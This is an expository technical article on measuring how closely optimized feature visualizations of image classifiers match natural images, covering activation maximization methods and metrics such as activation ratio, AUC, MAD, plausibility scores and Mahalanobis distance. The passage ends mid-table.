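# Measuring how closely optimized feature visualizations match natural images

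## Optimized images and what it means to compare them with natural ones

Feature visualization explains part of a neural network with a picture. A researcher picks one component of an image-recognition network and searches for an image that makes the component respond as strongly as possible. This image, also called a feature visualization, is evidence of what the component detects. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, 2019). Researchers studying an artificial network do not have to guess which pictures to test, because they can use calculus to compute how each pixel affects the response.

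Optimized images rarely look like photographs, even though the network was trained on photographs and normally receives them as input. Several research groups have therefore tried to measure how similarly the network processes optimized and natural images.

### Layers, units and logits

An image classifier passes an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Most of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose usual version has 1,000 classes.

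The two dominant designs are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50 or GoogLeNet (also known as Inception-V1), slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly that filter responds at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch and its position as a list of numbers, and mixes information between patches through self-attention.

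A "unit" is whatever part of the network the picture is meant to explain. It can be a single neuron (one channel at one position), a whole channel, a class logit, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons). Transformers have no convolutional filter maps, so *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats one coordinate of the patch representations as a channel and pools it over all patches.

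### Activation maximization

Write $a(x)$ for the unit's activation on image $x$. The search then has the form

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

where $R$ is a penalty on unrealistic images and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the version without a penalty in 2009 under the name activation maximization. The network's own parameters stay frozen throughout. The search usually starts from random noise, computes the gradient (how much the objective would change if each pixel changed slightly), and moves the whole image a small step uphill:

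$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The step sizes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are chosen by trial and error, and $\epsilon_2$ absorbs the weight $\lambda$. The loop ends after a set number of steps or once the activation passes a threshold. Since the problem is not convex, the procedure moves towards a local maximum, which may not be the global one.

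An image for a class output can be optimized to maximize either the class's logit or its probability. The probability, $e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$, can rise because competing logits fall while the target logit barely changes, so Zhu and Cangelosi prefer the logit. However, an image that maximizes the "hartebeest" logit will probably also raise the "impala" logit, because the two antelopes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend the softmax in their survey when the aim is to show what is unique to a unit. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better-looking images from logits, but they leave open whether this is because the probability can rise through falling competing logits or because softmax is hard to optimize through. The main benchmark of such images, discussed below, uses logits.

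Without a penalty or some other constraint, the search tends to produce something like television static. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognize but that networks assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence, including white noise classified as a lion. This is partly because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 adjustable numbers, hardly any combination of which looks like a photograph, and gradient ascent changes each number without regard to its neighbours. Networks are also sensitive to faint high-frequency patterns (rapid changes from one pixel to the next). The same weakness makes adversarial examples possible, where an imperceptible change to a photograph flips the predicted class.

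The network's architecture seems to add to the problem. Many convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, and Olah and colleagues show that each such operation leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They say they do not fully understand the noise. Some of the 2014 fooling images came from evolutionary search, which needs no gradient, so gradient artefacts are unlikely to be the only cause.

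### Ways of keeping the image closer to a photograph

Most research on feature visualization since then has focused on suppressing the noise. Olah and colleagues place the remedies on a spectrum from unconstrained search to picking real photographs from a dataset. Between these are penalties on high frequencies, random transformations of the image during the search, and learned image priors, which are generative models that restrict the search to realistic pictures. Every remedy has a drawback. For example, a penalty on high frequencies also removes genuine edges.

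The simplest method in the published comparisons adjusts pixels directly. At each step it randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before computing the gradient, so only patterns that survive small disturbances build up. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, call this baseline CBR and run it with ten transformations.

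The Fourier method of Olah and colleagues describes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. It rescales the frequencies so that coarse structure forms more easily than fine grain, and it separates the colour channels using colour correlations measured on the training set. The method still applies random transformations. The published images took 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. Olah and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

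On newer networks the noise returned. Fel and colleagues averaged the frequency content of Fourier visualizations for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer, ten per class, and found far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs have. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Their own method, MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization), starts from that observation. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over a set of natural images and optimizes the phases alone:

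$$x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi^*}), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of natural images and $\varphi^*$ the optimized phases. The authors justify the choice with experiments in which human object recognition depended much more on phase than on magnitude. The only remaining transformations are random crops and added noise. A MACO image has a natural frequency profile by construction, but that alone does not make the image natural, since the same magnitudes with random phases give a cloudy texture.

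Small settings matter more than one might expect. The benchmark images used crops averaging 25% of the image. According to DEEL's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, the authors' software library by default shrinks the crop size from 50% to 5% over 256 steps. Someone who runs the library with its default settings will therefore not get quite the same images as those behind the published scores.

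*Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) optimizes images without an explicit penalty. It starts with a small, low-resolution patch and enlarges it in seven stages of 400 steps each, randomly shifting its position and colours throughout. The gradual enlargement keeps the object near the centre, and the same settings work for both convolutional networks and transformers.

Two further methods use natural activation statistics, which describe how a network's activations are distributed over real images. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepInversion, which pulls the means and variances of the activations towards values that many convolutional networks store during training. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximization with the goal of matching the image's activations to those of a chosen set of photographs.

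### Why resemblance to natural input is in question

Researchers could avoid this difficulty by looking only at the photographs that activate a unit most, but those photographs also contain things the unit may not be responding to. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, researchers can't tell from that picture alone whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. Olah and colleagues write that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes."

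Feature visualizations are used as evidence of how a network works on ordinary images, but they look very different from those images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell photographs from feature visualizations, including half-finished ones, and it was right 99.49% of the time on held-out images. The visualizations are out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the images the network was trained on, so the network's response to them need not carry over to photographs.

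Geirhos and colleagues wired their classifier into a network as a switch, which gave them a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. Rewiring the whole last layer this way scrambled every class visualization, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They acknowledge that such tampering may seldom be realistic, but it shows that a unit's visualization can fail to match its behaviour on natural images. Whether this happens in an untampered network has to be measured.

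The existing measurements address four separate questions:

- **Strength.** How does the unit's activation on the optimized image compare with its activation on real images?
- **Closeness.** How far does the image lie from real images of the same kind, with distance computed from a network's activations?
- **Recognition.** Do other networks, which played no part in making the image, assign it to the intended class?
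- **Internal processing.** Does the image produce activations like those of real images in the layers leading up to the unit?

Much of this work concerns class logits because their reference sets are easier to define. Everyone agrees which photographs belong in the reference set for the "lemon" logit, but someone has to choose them for a channel halfway up the network. Fel and colleagues, who describe their scores as the first attempt at a systematic evaluation, state that the scores apply only to logits.

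A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that activation maximization on the "lemon" logit produces an image filled with pitted yellow rind, with no outline of a fruit. The logit reaches 31, while the best lemon photograph in the reference set reaches 24, so the image activates the unit strongly, though the excess may be a concern. Five of six other networks also label it a lemon, perhaps because they too rely on the texture. Yet it lies far from every real lemon in feature space, because no photograph in the set is all rind. In the middle layers, where units respond to outlines and round shapes, its activations resemble those of lemon photographs no more than those of bus photographs. A dull snapshot of half a lemon behind a jug would give mostly opposite results, with weak activation and low-confidence labels from the other networks, but a typical position among natural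 images.

### Natural-looking, faithful, legible

All four questions concern fidelity to natural inputs, which people often confuse with faithfulness to the model. A visualization is faithful to the model if what it shows comes from the network under study and plays a part in how that network works. If the invented network identifies lemons by their rind, the unnatural picture of rind is faithful to it. Fel and colleagues point out that a visualization may have to depart from natural image statistics to reveal a spurious feature, and that it would then score worse on their own measures.

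The opposite failure is easier to overlook. A generative model trained on photographs might add leaves and a wooden bowl to the lemon. The picture would look much better, but we couldn't tell whether the bowl came from the classifier or the generator. Fel and colleagues similarly left methods with learned priors out of their benchmark because the prior forces the images to look natural and so guarantees good distances.

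Geirhos and colleagues offer a stricter test of whether a visualization reflects the network. They call a visualization method unreliable if one can change a unit's visualizations without changing its behaviour on relevant test data. Their formula, however, describes the converse failure, in which two units share a visualization but behave differently. Either failure would undermine the method, and neither can be detected from a single image, however natural it looks.

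Legibility is a separate property because it depends on the viewer. An image is legible if a person can say what it shows, even if it isn't realistic. Görgün and colleagues concede that VITAL's images are less realistic than photographs and sometimes resemble paintings by Édouard Manet, but they argue that people can still see what a painting depicts. The rind picture might be less legible, since many people would take it for a sponge. A legible image can also mislead. In the rewired network, the donut is easy to recognize, but the unit it is supposed to explain responds to feathers.

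## Activation strength relative to natural images

The simplest check on an optimized image is to compare how strongly it activates its unit with how strongly photographs do. There are four common ways to express the result, and they can give quite different impressions of the same image.

### Ratio, percentile, AUC and MAD

The activation ratio divides the optimized image's activation by the dataset maximum, which is the unit's highest activation over a reference set $\mathcal{D}$ of natural images:

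$$\text{ratio}(x^*) = \frac{a(x^*)}{\max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} a(x)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that no photograph in the set activates the unit as strongly as the optimized image does. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) call this measure relative activation and call images that score above 1 "super stimuli".

The percentile is the percentage of photographs in the reference set with a lower activation than the optimized image. It depends only on rank, so every optimized image whose activation exceeds the dataset maximum scores 100.

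AUC and MAD compare two sets of images. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use them to test verbal descriptions of neurons, such as "striped fur". A text-to-image model draws pictures of the description, and if the description is right, the neuron should respond more to these pictures than to a control set of random photographs. Nothing in the formulas requires the pictures to come from a text prompt, so they work for optimized images too. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the activations on the control images and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ those on the images under test. Then

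$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j]$$

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked test image scores higher than a randomly picked control image. It also equals the average percentile of the test images among the controls, divided by 100. A value of 0.5 means that neither set tends to score higher.

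MAD, the mean activation difference, is

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \bar a)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the two means. The denominator is the standard deviation of the control set alone, and the spread of the test images plays no part. With a single test image, MAD is an ordinary z-score.

Suppose the reference set for the invented lemon unit from the previous section holds ten lemon photographs with logits of 18, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 21, 21, 22 and 24. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is 2. Three runs of activation maximization from different random starts produce images with logits of 21.5, 22.5 and 31.

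| Logit of optimized image | Activation ratio | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5 | 0.90 | 80 |
| 22.5 | 0.94 | 90 |
| 31 | 1.29 | 100 |

The first optimized image produces a higher activation than eight of the ten photographs, the second than nine, and the third than all ten. The optimized image is therefore higher in 27 of 30 pairs, so AUC is 0.90. The optimized images have a mean activation of 25, so MAD is (25 − 20) / 2 = 2.5.

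Suppose the third image had reached 61 instead of 31. Its percentile would still be 100 and AUC would still be 0.90, but its ratio would be 2.54 and MAD would be 7.5. Percentile and AUC can therefore identify weak images, but they don't measure how far a strong image overshoots. MAD increases with overshoot, but a single image can dominate it. Without the third image, MAD in the original example would be 1.0.

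### What moves the result

All four numbers depend on choices unrelated to how natural the image is, most obviously the size of the reference set. Xiao and Kreiman optimized an image for the goldfish output of CaffeNet, a version of the 2012 network AlexNet, and reached an activation of 72.42. The best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs reached 30.67, and the best of all 1.4 million reached 40.55. The optimized image's ratio is therefore 2.36 against the smaller set and 1.79 against the larger one. Across units, Xiao and Kreiman found that the maximum kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of photographs, so a ratio means little without the size of the set. The variety of the photographs also matters, since those from only ten categories gave lower maxima in the later layers than the same number from all categories.

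For AUC and MAD, the choice of control images can matter more than their number. Kopf and colleagues use random validation photographs, most of which are unrelated to the unit. Generated pictures of the correct class then score an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 on the class outputs of four networks, and their average MAD ranges from 6.46 for ResNet18 to 13.12 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. *LINE* (2026), which has a language model propose and refine descriptions of neurons, uses the same kind of control. It is much harder to score well against photographs that activate the unit strongly. Comparing the three lemon images with only the top three photographs lowers AUC from 0.90 to 0.67 and MAD from 2.5 to about 1.7.

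A single unusual photograph can set a dataset's maximum activation, which is a reason to compare against a high percentile instead. For a class logit, that percentile should use only photographs of the class, because a percentile over the whole dataset can be too low. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class, so the 99th percentile of the whole set leaves 500 photographs above it, ten times the number of lemon photographs. An optimized image could reach that level on the lemon logit and still activate it less than every lemon photograph does. For intermediate channels, researchers usually use the extreme tail. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), which tested how well people predict activations, took its strongly activating photographs from the top 110 of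 the 50,000, or the top 0.22%.

The ratio also depends on how the photographs are cropped. Borowski and colleagues shrink each photograph and keep its central square, so a feature near the edge may be lost. To choose reference images for an intermediate neuron, Görgün and colleagues cut the training photographs into 64-pixel patches, enlarge them and rank them by activation. A patch showing only a dog's ear will probably activate an ear detector more than a photograph of the whole dog would. The maximum over patches should therefore be higher than the maximum over photographs, which would lower the ratio for the same optimized image.

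We must also choose how to turn a channel's map of activations into one number. Borowski and colleagues and Kopf and colleagues both take the average over all positions. Suppose a channel has a 7 by 7 map. A photograph produces an activation of 10 at five positions and 0 at the other 44, while an optimized image that repeats one motif across the frame produces 6 everywhere. The averages are about 1.0 and 6, so the ratio of the optimized image's activation to the photograph's is 5.9. If we take the maximum over positions instead, the ratio is 0.6. Optimized images often do repeat a motif, so averaging tends to favour them. The same problem arises in a vision transformer, where the positions are patches. ViT-B/16 divides a standard 224-pixel image into 196 patches and usually adds one extra position that collects information for classification, so we must also decide whether to include that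 position.

The ratio is also flawed because it assumes zero is a meaningful baseline. Activations after a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, are never negative, but logits, transformer coordinates and channels before the ReLU can be. If the best photograph reaches −2 and the optimized image reaches −1, the ratio is 0.5 even though the optimized image activates the unit more. The baseline matters even when logits are positive. Adding 10 to every class's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the lemon image's ratio from 31/24 = 1.29 to 41/34 = 1.21. This shift doesn't affect AUC or MAD.

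The formula above understates AUC for units whose activation is often zero, because it gives no credit for ties. The usual convention counts each tie as half a win. If a unit has an activation of zero on 80% of the images in both sets, 64% of the pairs are ties, and two identical distributions would score 0.18 instead of 0.5.

A low ratio may reflect a poor search as much as anything about the unit. When Xiao and Kreiman repeated their search from ten other random starting points, the standard deviation of the final activation was below 10%. But in the later layers, starting from the 20 best photographs led to higher final activations than starting from random images, so the random starts had not found the strongest image available.

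### How far optimized images exceed photographs

Xiao and Kreiman designed XDream for experiments on living neurons, where gradients can't be computed. A genetic algorithm varies the input codes of a generative network, keeps the codes whose pictures excite the neuron most, and repeats this for 10,000 pictures in all. The 2020 tests instead used seven artificial networks, all now old, with 100 units from each of four layers per network. In 26 of the 28 layers, the optimized images activated the units significantly more than the best photograph in ImageNet did. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The reference set included CaffeNet's own training photographs, which made the comparison more demanding.

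The search used no gradients, and the generative network kept the images away from raw pixel noise. The static-like patterns that unconstrained gradient ascent produces therefore can't fully explain why the images produced stronger activations than photographs did.

Activations seem to exceed the natural range because the images are optimized, not because they are artificial. Kopf and colleagues used a text-to-image model to generate 50 pictures for each of 50 ImageNet classes, without optimizing them to activate the unit, and compared them with photographs of the same classes. In all four networks, including ViT-B/16, the median activation was slightly higher for the generated pictures, but the difference was within one standard deviation of zero.

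Geirhos and colleagues report that feature visualizations usually activate units substantially more than natural images do, and they describe a "large gap" between the two in a standard ResNet-50. They also show that someone could exploit this gap to manipulate visualizations. They added a second filter to each unit in one layer, made of the unit's own weights plus a different pattern, and gave it a negative bias large enough to keep it inactive on all the natural images they tested. Activation maximization overcame the bias and produced the hidden pattern. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet did not change. This result is somewhat indirect evidence about the original units, because the optimization could also raise the added filter's activation through the extra pattern.

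Geirhos and colleagues found a smaller gap between the activation ranges for visualizations and photographs in a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. A few photographs activated some units slightly more than the visualization did. They had to set the bias from the 99th percentile of natural activations instead of the maximum, which lowered the network's accuracy slightly, from 63.92% to 63.78%. Part of the gap in standard networks may come from the same oversensitivity that makes adversarial examples possible.

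The robust network's visualizations produced activations closer to those of natural images, but they still did not look natural. The classifier that Geirhos and colleagues had trained to recognize visualizations of a different network, Inception-V1, distinguished the robust network's visualizations from photographs with 99.19% accuracy.

There is less evidence on vision transformers. Zhu and Cangelosi optimized images for ViT-B/16, but they did not compare the resulting activations with the highest activations from natural images. Kopf and colleagues' transformer results are for images generated from text, so they don't show how far activation maximization exceeds natural images in these networks.

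### VITAL's test on intermediate neurons

The most direct recent comparison seems to contradict all this. Görgün and colleagues tested 90 intermediate neurons of a standard ResNet-50. For each neuron they made three images with each method, using different random seeds, and computed AUC and MAD against the 50 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most. The averages over the 90 neurons were:

| Method | AUC | MAD |
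|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.307 | −0.812 |
| MACO | 0.256 | −0.968 |
| VITAL | 0.556 | 0.159 |

Fourier images outscored top-50 photographs in only 31% of pairs, and MACO images did so in only 26%. Both methods maximize activation. If their images usually exceeded the dataset maximum, this share of pairs, which is the AUC, should be close to 1.

The choice of control explains some of the low scores. If the 50 images came from ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million photographs, they are the top 0.004%, and a score slightly below them is still a strong response. If higher activations become roughly exponentially rarer at the top of the range, a MAD of −1 corresponds to about the weakest of the 50. Fourier and MACO images would then typically activate the neuron about as strongly as the fiftieth-best photograph.

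The control can't be the whole explanation, though, because an image that activates a neuron more strongly than every photograph has an AUC of 1 whichever photographs are in the control set. Averaging could hide some such images, since the average would be 0.31 if 28 neurons had an AUC of 1 and the other 62 had an AUC of 0. But the 50 strongest photographs tend to have similar activations, so their standard deviation is small and an image far above them would have a large positive MAD. The average MAD is −0.81, so it's unlikely that many neurons had Fourier images far above the natural range.

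The more likely cause is how the images were made. Görgün and colleagues ran the Fourier method with MACO's small random crops, which are enlarged to full size before they reach the network. This favors patterns that activate the neuron when enlarged. If the network then receives the whole image, the same patterns appear much smaller and may activate the neuron less. Geirhos and colleagues used milder transformations (small shifts, rotations and changes of scale), so they optimized something close to the image they later tested. The Fourier and MACO class images from Görgün and colleagues are also often not classified as intended by the network they were optimized for, which fits this explanation. Measuring each image's activation both whole and in crops would test it directly. Until someone does, the table is better evidence about these particular settings than about activation maximization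 in general.

Görgün and colleagues treat higher values of both measures in the table as better. That suits the measures' original purpose, since a description that fits a neuron should beat random photographs by as much as possible. But when the control consists of the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly, an AUC of 0.5 and a MAD of 0 mean that the optimized images activate it about as much as those photographs do. Higher values mean that the optimized images overshoot natural activation, which is desirable when looking for the strongest possible stimulus but not when asking whether an image behaves like a natural input.

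VITAL ranks first whether the goal is to score higher or to match natural images, because its scores are both the highest and the closest to a match. The two rankings would differ only if a method overshot the activations of natural images. For example, an image set with an AUC of 1 and a MAD of 6 would rank first if higher is better, but last of the four if the goal is to match. VITAL's result is less surprising given that the method matches activations in earlier layers to those of 50 strongly activating patches. An image that does this well should activate the neuron about as much as the patches do.

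A perfect match on both AUC and MAD would still be weak evidence of similarity. If half the optimized images produced activations far above the natural range and half produced activations equally far below it, AUC would be 0.5 and MAD would be 0. Published comparisons should therefore include the spread across images and neurons as well as the averages.

Comparing scores across papers is also risky because they depend on the control set. Kopf and colleagues report an AUC of 0.44 and a MAD of −0.08 for the MILAN method's descriptions of neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, and they regard MILAN's results as close to random guessing. VITAL's scores are only a little higher, but they come from a far more demanding comparison.

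### Activations that are too low or too high

If hundreds of photographs activate a unit more than its optimized image does, there is little reason to believe that the image shows what the unit responds to most. The search may have stopped early or got stuck, or the penalty for unrealistic images may have been too strong. The researcher may also have optimized one quantity and measured another, for example by maximizing the activation at a single position and then averaging over the whole map. These are problems with the procedure, so it makes sense to rerun the search with different settings before drawing any conclusion about the unit.

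A very high activation has at least two possible causes. The image may contain the right feature in a purer or more plentiful form than any photograph, such as a frame filled with lemon rind. Xiao and Kreiman hope for something like this, since the stimulus that most activates a neuron may not be in any collection of photographs. Or the image may trigger a sensitivity that natural images never do, as with the hidden filters that Geirhos and colleagues added. The activation alone isn't enough to tell which cause applies. Either way, the unit is operating outside its usual range, so its response is poor evidence of what it does on ordinary input. Borowski and colleagues are also concerned that activation-maximizing images may miss other features that bring the unit to, say, 70% of its maximum.

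One possible remedy is to stop the search at a chosen activation, such as the 99th percentile of activations on the relevant photographs. Geirhos and colleagues raise a similar idea as a defence against their hidden filters, but expect that an attacker who knew about the limit could easily get around it. In an untampered network, a limit would at least remove the overshoot. It wouldn't make the image natural, because many very different images can produce the same activation. In an ablation of MACO, Fel and colleagues test how logit size relates to closeness to real photographs.

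## Distance of a single image from natural images

An optimized image can activate its target unit as strongly as a photograph does and still look like static, so researchers also measure how far the image is from a set of photographs. Some compare pixel statistics. Others compare features, meaning a network's activations at some layer, or train a classifier to distinguish optimized images from photographs.

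### Frequency content

Averaging the strength of each wave in the Fourier transform, $|\mathcal{F}(x)|$, over $n$ optimized images and over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of photographs gives two spectra to compare:

$$S_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\mathcal{F}(x_i^*)|, \qquad S_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Fel and colleagues plotted both when they found the excess of high frequencies in a vision transformer's Fourier visualizations. They suspect that the Fourier method's boost to coarse structure stops working in very deep networks, and report that adding more random transformations doesn't help.

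The published comparison is a pair of plots without a score. To score one image, a researcher could average its spectrum over all directions, which leaves one value per frequency, and check whether each value falls within the range found in photographs. The range matters because photographs differ a lot, so a picture of gravel has much more fine detail than one of clear sky, and neither matches the average.

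MACO images match the average spectrum by construction, whatever they depict. Before any clipping of pixel values, they are too regular, because they all have the same magnitudes while those of photographs vary around the average. Comparing spectra helps detect noise but is little help in judging whether an image contains a plausible object.

### The plausibility score

Fel and colleagues compare content using a plausibility score. They record a network's intermediate-layer activations for the optimized image and for ImageNet photographs of the intended class. The score is the distance between the optimized image's activations and those of the nearest photograph, so a lower score means a closer match.

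The method comes from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, who wanted to catch inputs unlike a network's training data. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$ at the second-to-last layer. Sun and colleagues scale each feature vector to length 1, sort the reference images by their distance from the test image, and take the distance to the $k$-th nearest:

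$$z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}, \qquad r_k(z^*) = \|z^* - z_{(k)}\|_2$$

They reject the test image if $r_k$ is above a threshold, which they typically set so that 95% of ordinary images pass.

Sun and colleagues report that the scaling reduced the share of unusual images wrongly accepted at that threshold by 61.05%. Ordinary images tend to have longer feature vectors than unusual ones, so without scaling, two ordinary images can be far apart just because both vectors are long.

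Optimized images can cause the opposite problem, since the search pushes activations up. Suppose a network has only two features, yellowness and roundness, and the reference set holds two lemon photographs with features (6, 8) and (8, 6). We compare an optimized image with a grey blur:

| Image | Features | Distance without scaling | Distance after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized image | (18, 24) | 20 | 0 |
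| Grey blur | (2, 1) | 7.8 | 0.18 |

The optimized image has the same proportions of yellowness and roundness as the first photograph, but three times as much of both. Without scaling, the blur counts as closer to a lemon than the optimized image does. Scaling removes this difference in strength, so the optimized image matches the photograph perfectly. An unscaled distance therefore partly repeats the measurement of activation strength.

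The published plausibility scores can't come from vectors of length 1. Two such vectors are never more than 2 apart, and the lowest score in the main benchmark is 1,097. Even the sum of the distances for all 500 test images at one layer would be at most 1,000. Unscaled features could easily produce scores this large. One layer of ViT-B/16 has 197 positions with 768 numbers each, or about 151,000 numbers, and a typical difference of 4 per number would give a distance of about 1,560. If the score uses whole layers, it also depends on layout, because moving a lemon from the left of the frame to the right changes many of those numbers.

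Fel and colleagues also depart from the original method in their choice of $k$. Sun and colleagues used $k = 1000$ when comparing against the full ImageNet training set, and $k = 10$ worked best when they kept only 1% of it. Fel and colleagues use $k = 1$, so one odd photograph can determine the score. The invented picture of lemon rind is far from every lemon photograph, but adding a single close-up of rind to the reference set could bring its score close to zero. Using the distance to the tenth-nearest photograph would avoid this. Adding photographs can also only lower the nearest distance, so a plausibility score, like an activation ratio, should be reported with the size of its reference set.

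A baseline of held-out photographs would make the score much easier to interpret. We could measure the distance from each lemon photograph to its nearest neighbour among the others and see where the optimized image's score falls in that distribution. Without this, we can't tell whether a score of 1,097 means the image is close to natural photographs or very far from them.

The baseline would also help identify images that are too close to natural images. If photographs scatter independently in many directions around a class average, two photographs are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the average. An image whose features match the average for lemons could therefore have a lower score than a real photograph of a lemon. The sensible target is the distance between photographs rather than zero.

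### MACO's scores and their changing scale

Fel and colleagues made 500 images per network, each optimized to maximize the logit of one ImageNet class. The networks were two vision transformers, ViT and FlexiViT (a version that accepts different patch sizes), and one convolutional network, ResNetV2. The CBR method adjusts pixels directly.

| Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
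| Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| CBR | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |

MACO's scores are 19%, 40% and 32% below those of the Fourier method. Fourier and CBR differ by only 3% to 5%, and since the table gives no spread across images, it's hard to tell how meaningful that gap is. Comparisons between networks are even less reliable because their features may have different scales, so ViT's lower score for MACO doesn't mean that its images are more natural than FlexiViT's.

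An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method one after another, gives some idea of where the improvement comes from. One of those parts is a transparency mask. MACO adds up the gradients during the search and fades out regions where they were weak, so that a viewer sees only what the network attended to. The results for FlexiViT were:

| Setting | Plausibility score | Logit |
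|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.68 | 5.12 |
| MACO without mask | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| MACO without mask or crops | 680.1 | 8.18 |
| MACO without mask, crops or noise | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 12.4 |

Fel and colleagues conclude that a high logit trades off against closeness to photographs. This looks right within each method. Removing crops and noise from MACO more than doubles the logit and moves the images further from photographs. Part of that extra distance may be overshoot, if the features are unscaled and grow with the logit. The trade-off is less consistent across methods, because full MACO has both a higher logit and a lower distance than the full Fourier method.

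Removing the mask raises MACO's distance by 46.2, although Fel and colleagues describe it as mainly a post-processing step that doesn't significantly affect the scores. MACO's lead over the Fourier method then shrinks from 101.6 to 55.4. Natural magnitudes alone seem to contribute less, since MACO leads by 28.6 when neither method uses transformations and there is no mask. The Fourier method with its transformations scores better than MACO without the mask, crops or noise.

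The scores also differ in scale between the two tables. MACO on FlexiViT scores 1,473 in the benchmark and 571.68 in the ablation, and the Fourier method scores 1,815 and 673.3. The ratios are 2.58 and 2.70, so a change of units can't be the whole explanation. The FID values, which compare whole sets of images, also differ between the tables, which suggests that the images or the reference photographs were different. The supplement repeats the optimization settings but gives no reason for the discrepancy. A different layer or number of features would be enough to change the scale. Until someone publishes the exact procedure, these scores are only safe to compare within one table and one network.

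Görgün and colleagues plotted second-to-last-layer features for five dog breeds using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat page so that close neighbours stay close. The photographs formed five clusters. Fourier images of all five breeds collapsed onto one point away from the photographs, DeepInversion images fell into the correct clusters, and VITAL images fell near the cluster centres. Because t-SNE distorts long distances, the plot can't show how far the Fourier images are from the photographs. It does show that Fourier images made for five different classes had nearly the same features, which an average plausibility score would hide.

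Görgün and colleagues say it is hard to recognize a dog in the DeepInversion images, even though the images lie among photographs of the right breed in the network's feature space. Any feature distance can have this problem, because it can only measure differences that the feature extractor preserves.

### Mahalanobis distance

Nearest-neighbour distance treats every direction in feature space alike. If photographs of lemons vary widely in brightness but hardly at all in shape, a small departure in shape is more unusual than a large one in brightness. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring distance relative to the spread of the photographs:

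$$D_M(x^*) = \sqrt{(\phi(x^*) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x^*) - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average feature vector of the reference photographs, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Suppose the two features are yellowness and pitted texture. Both average 10 over the lemon photographs, both have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3, because photographs that show a lot of yellow skin usually also show a lot of pits. The photographs then form a long, narrow cloud, with a standard deviation of about 2.65 along the diagonal where both features rise together and 1 perpendicular to it.

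| Image | Features | Straight-line distance from average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, pitted lemon | (13, 13) | 4.24 | 1.60 |
| Yellow but smooth object | (12, 8) | 2.83 | 2.83 |

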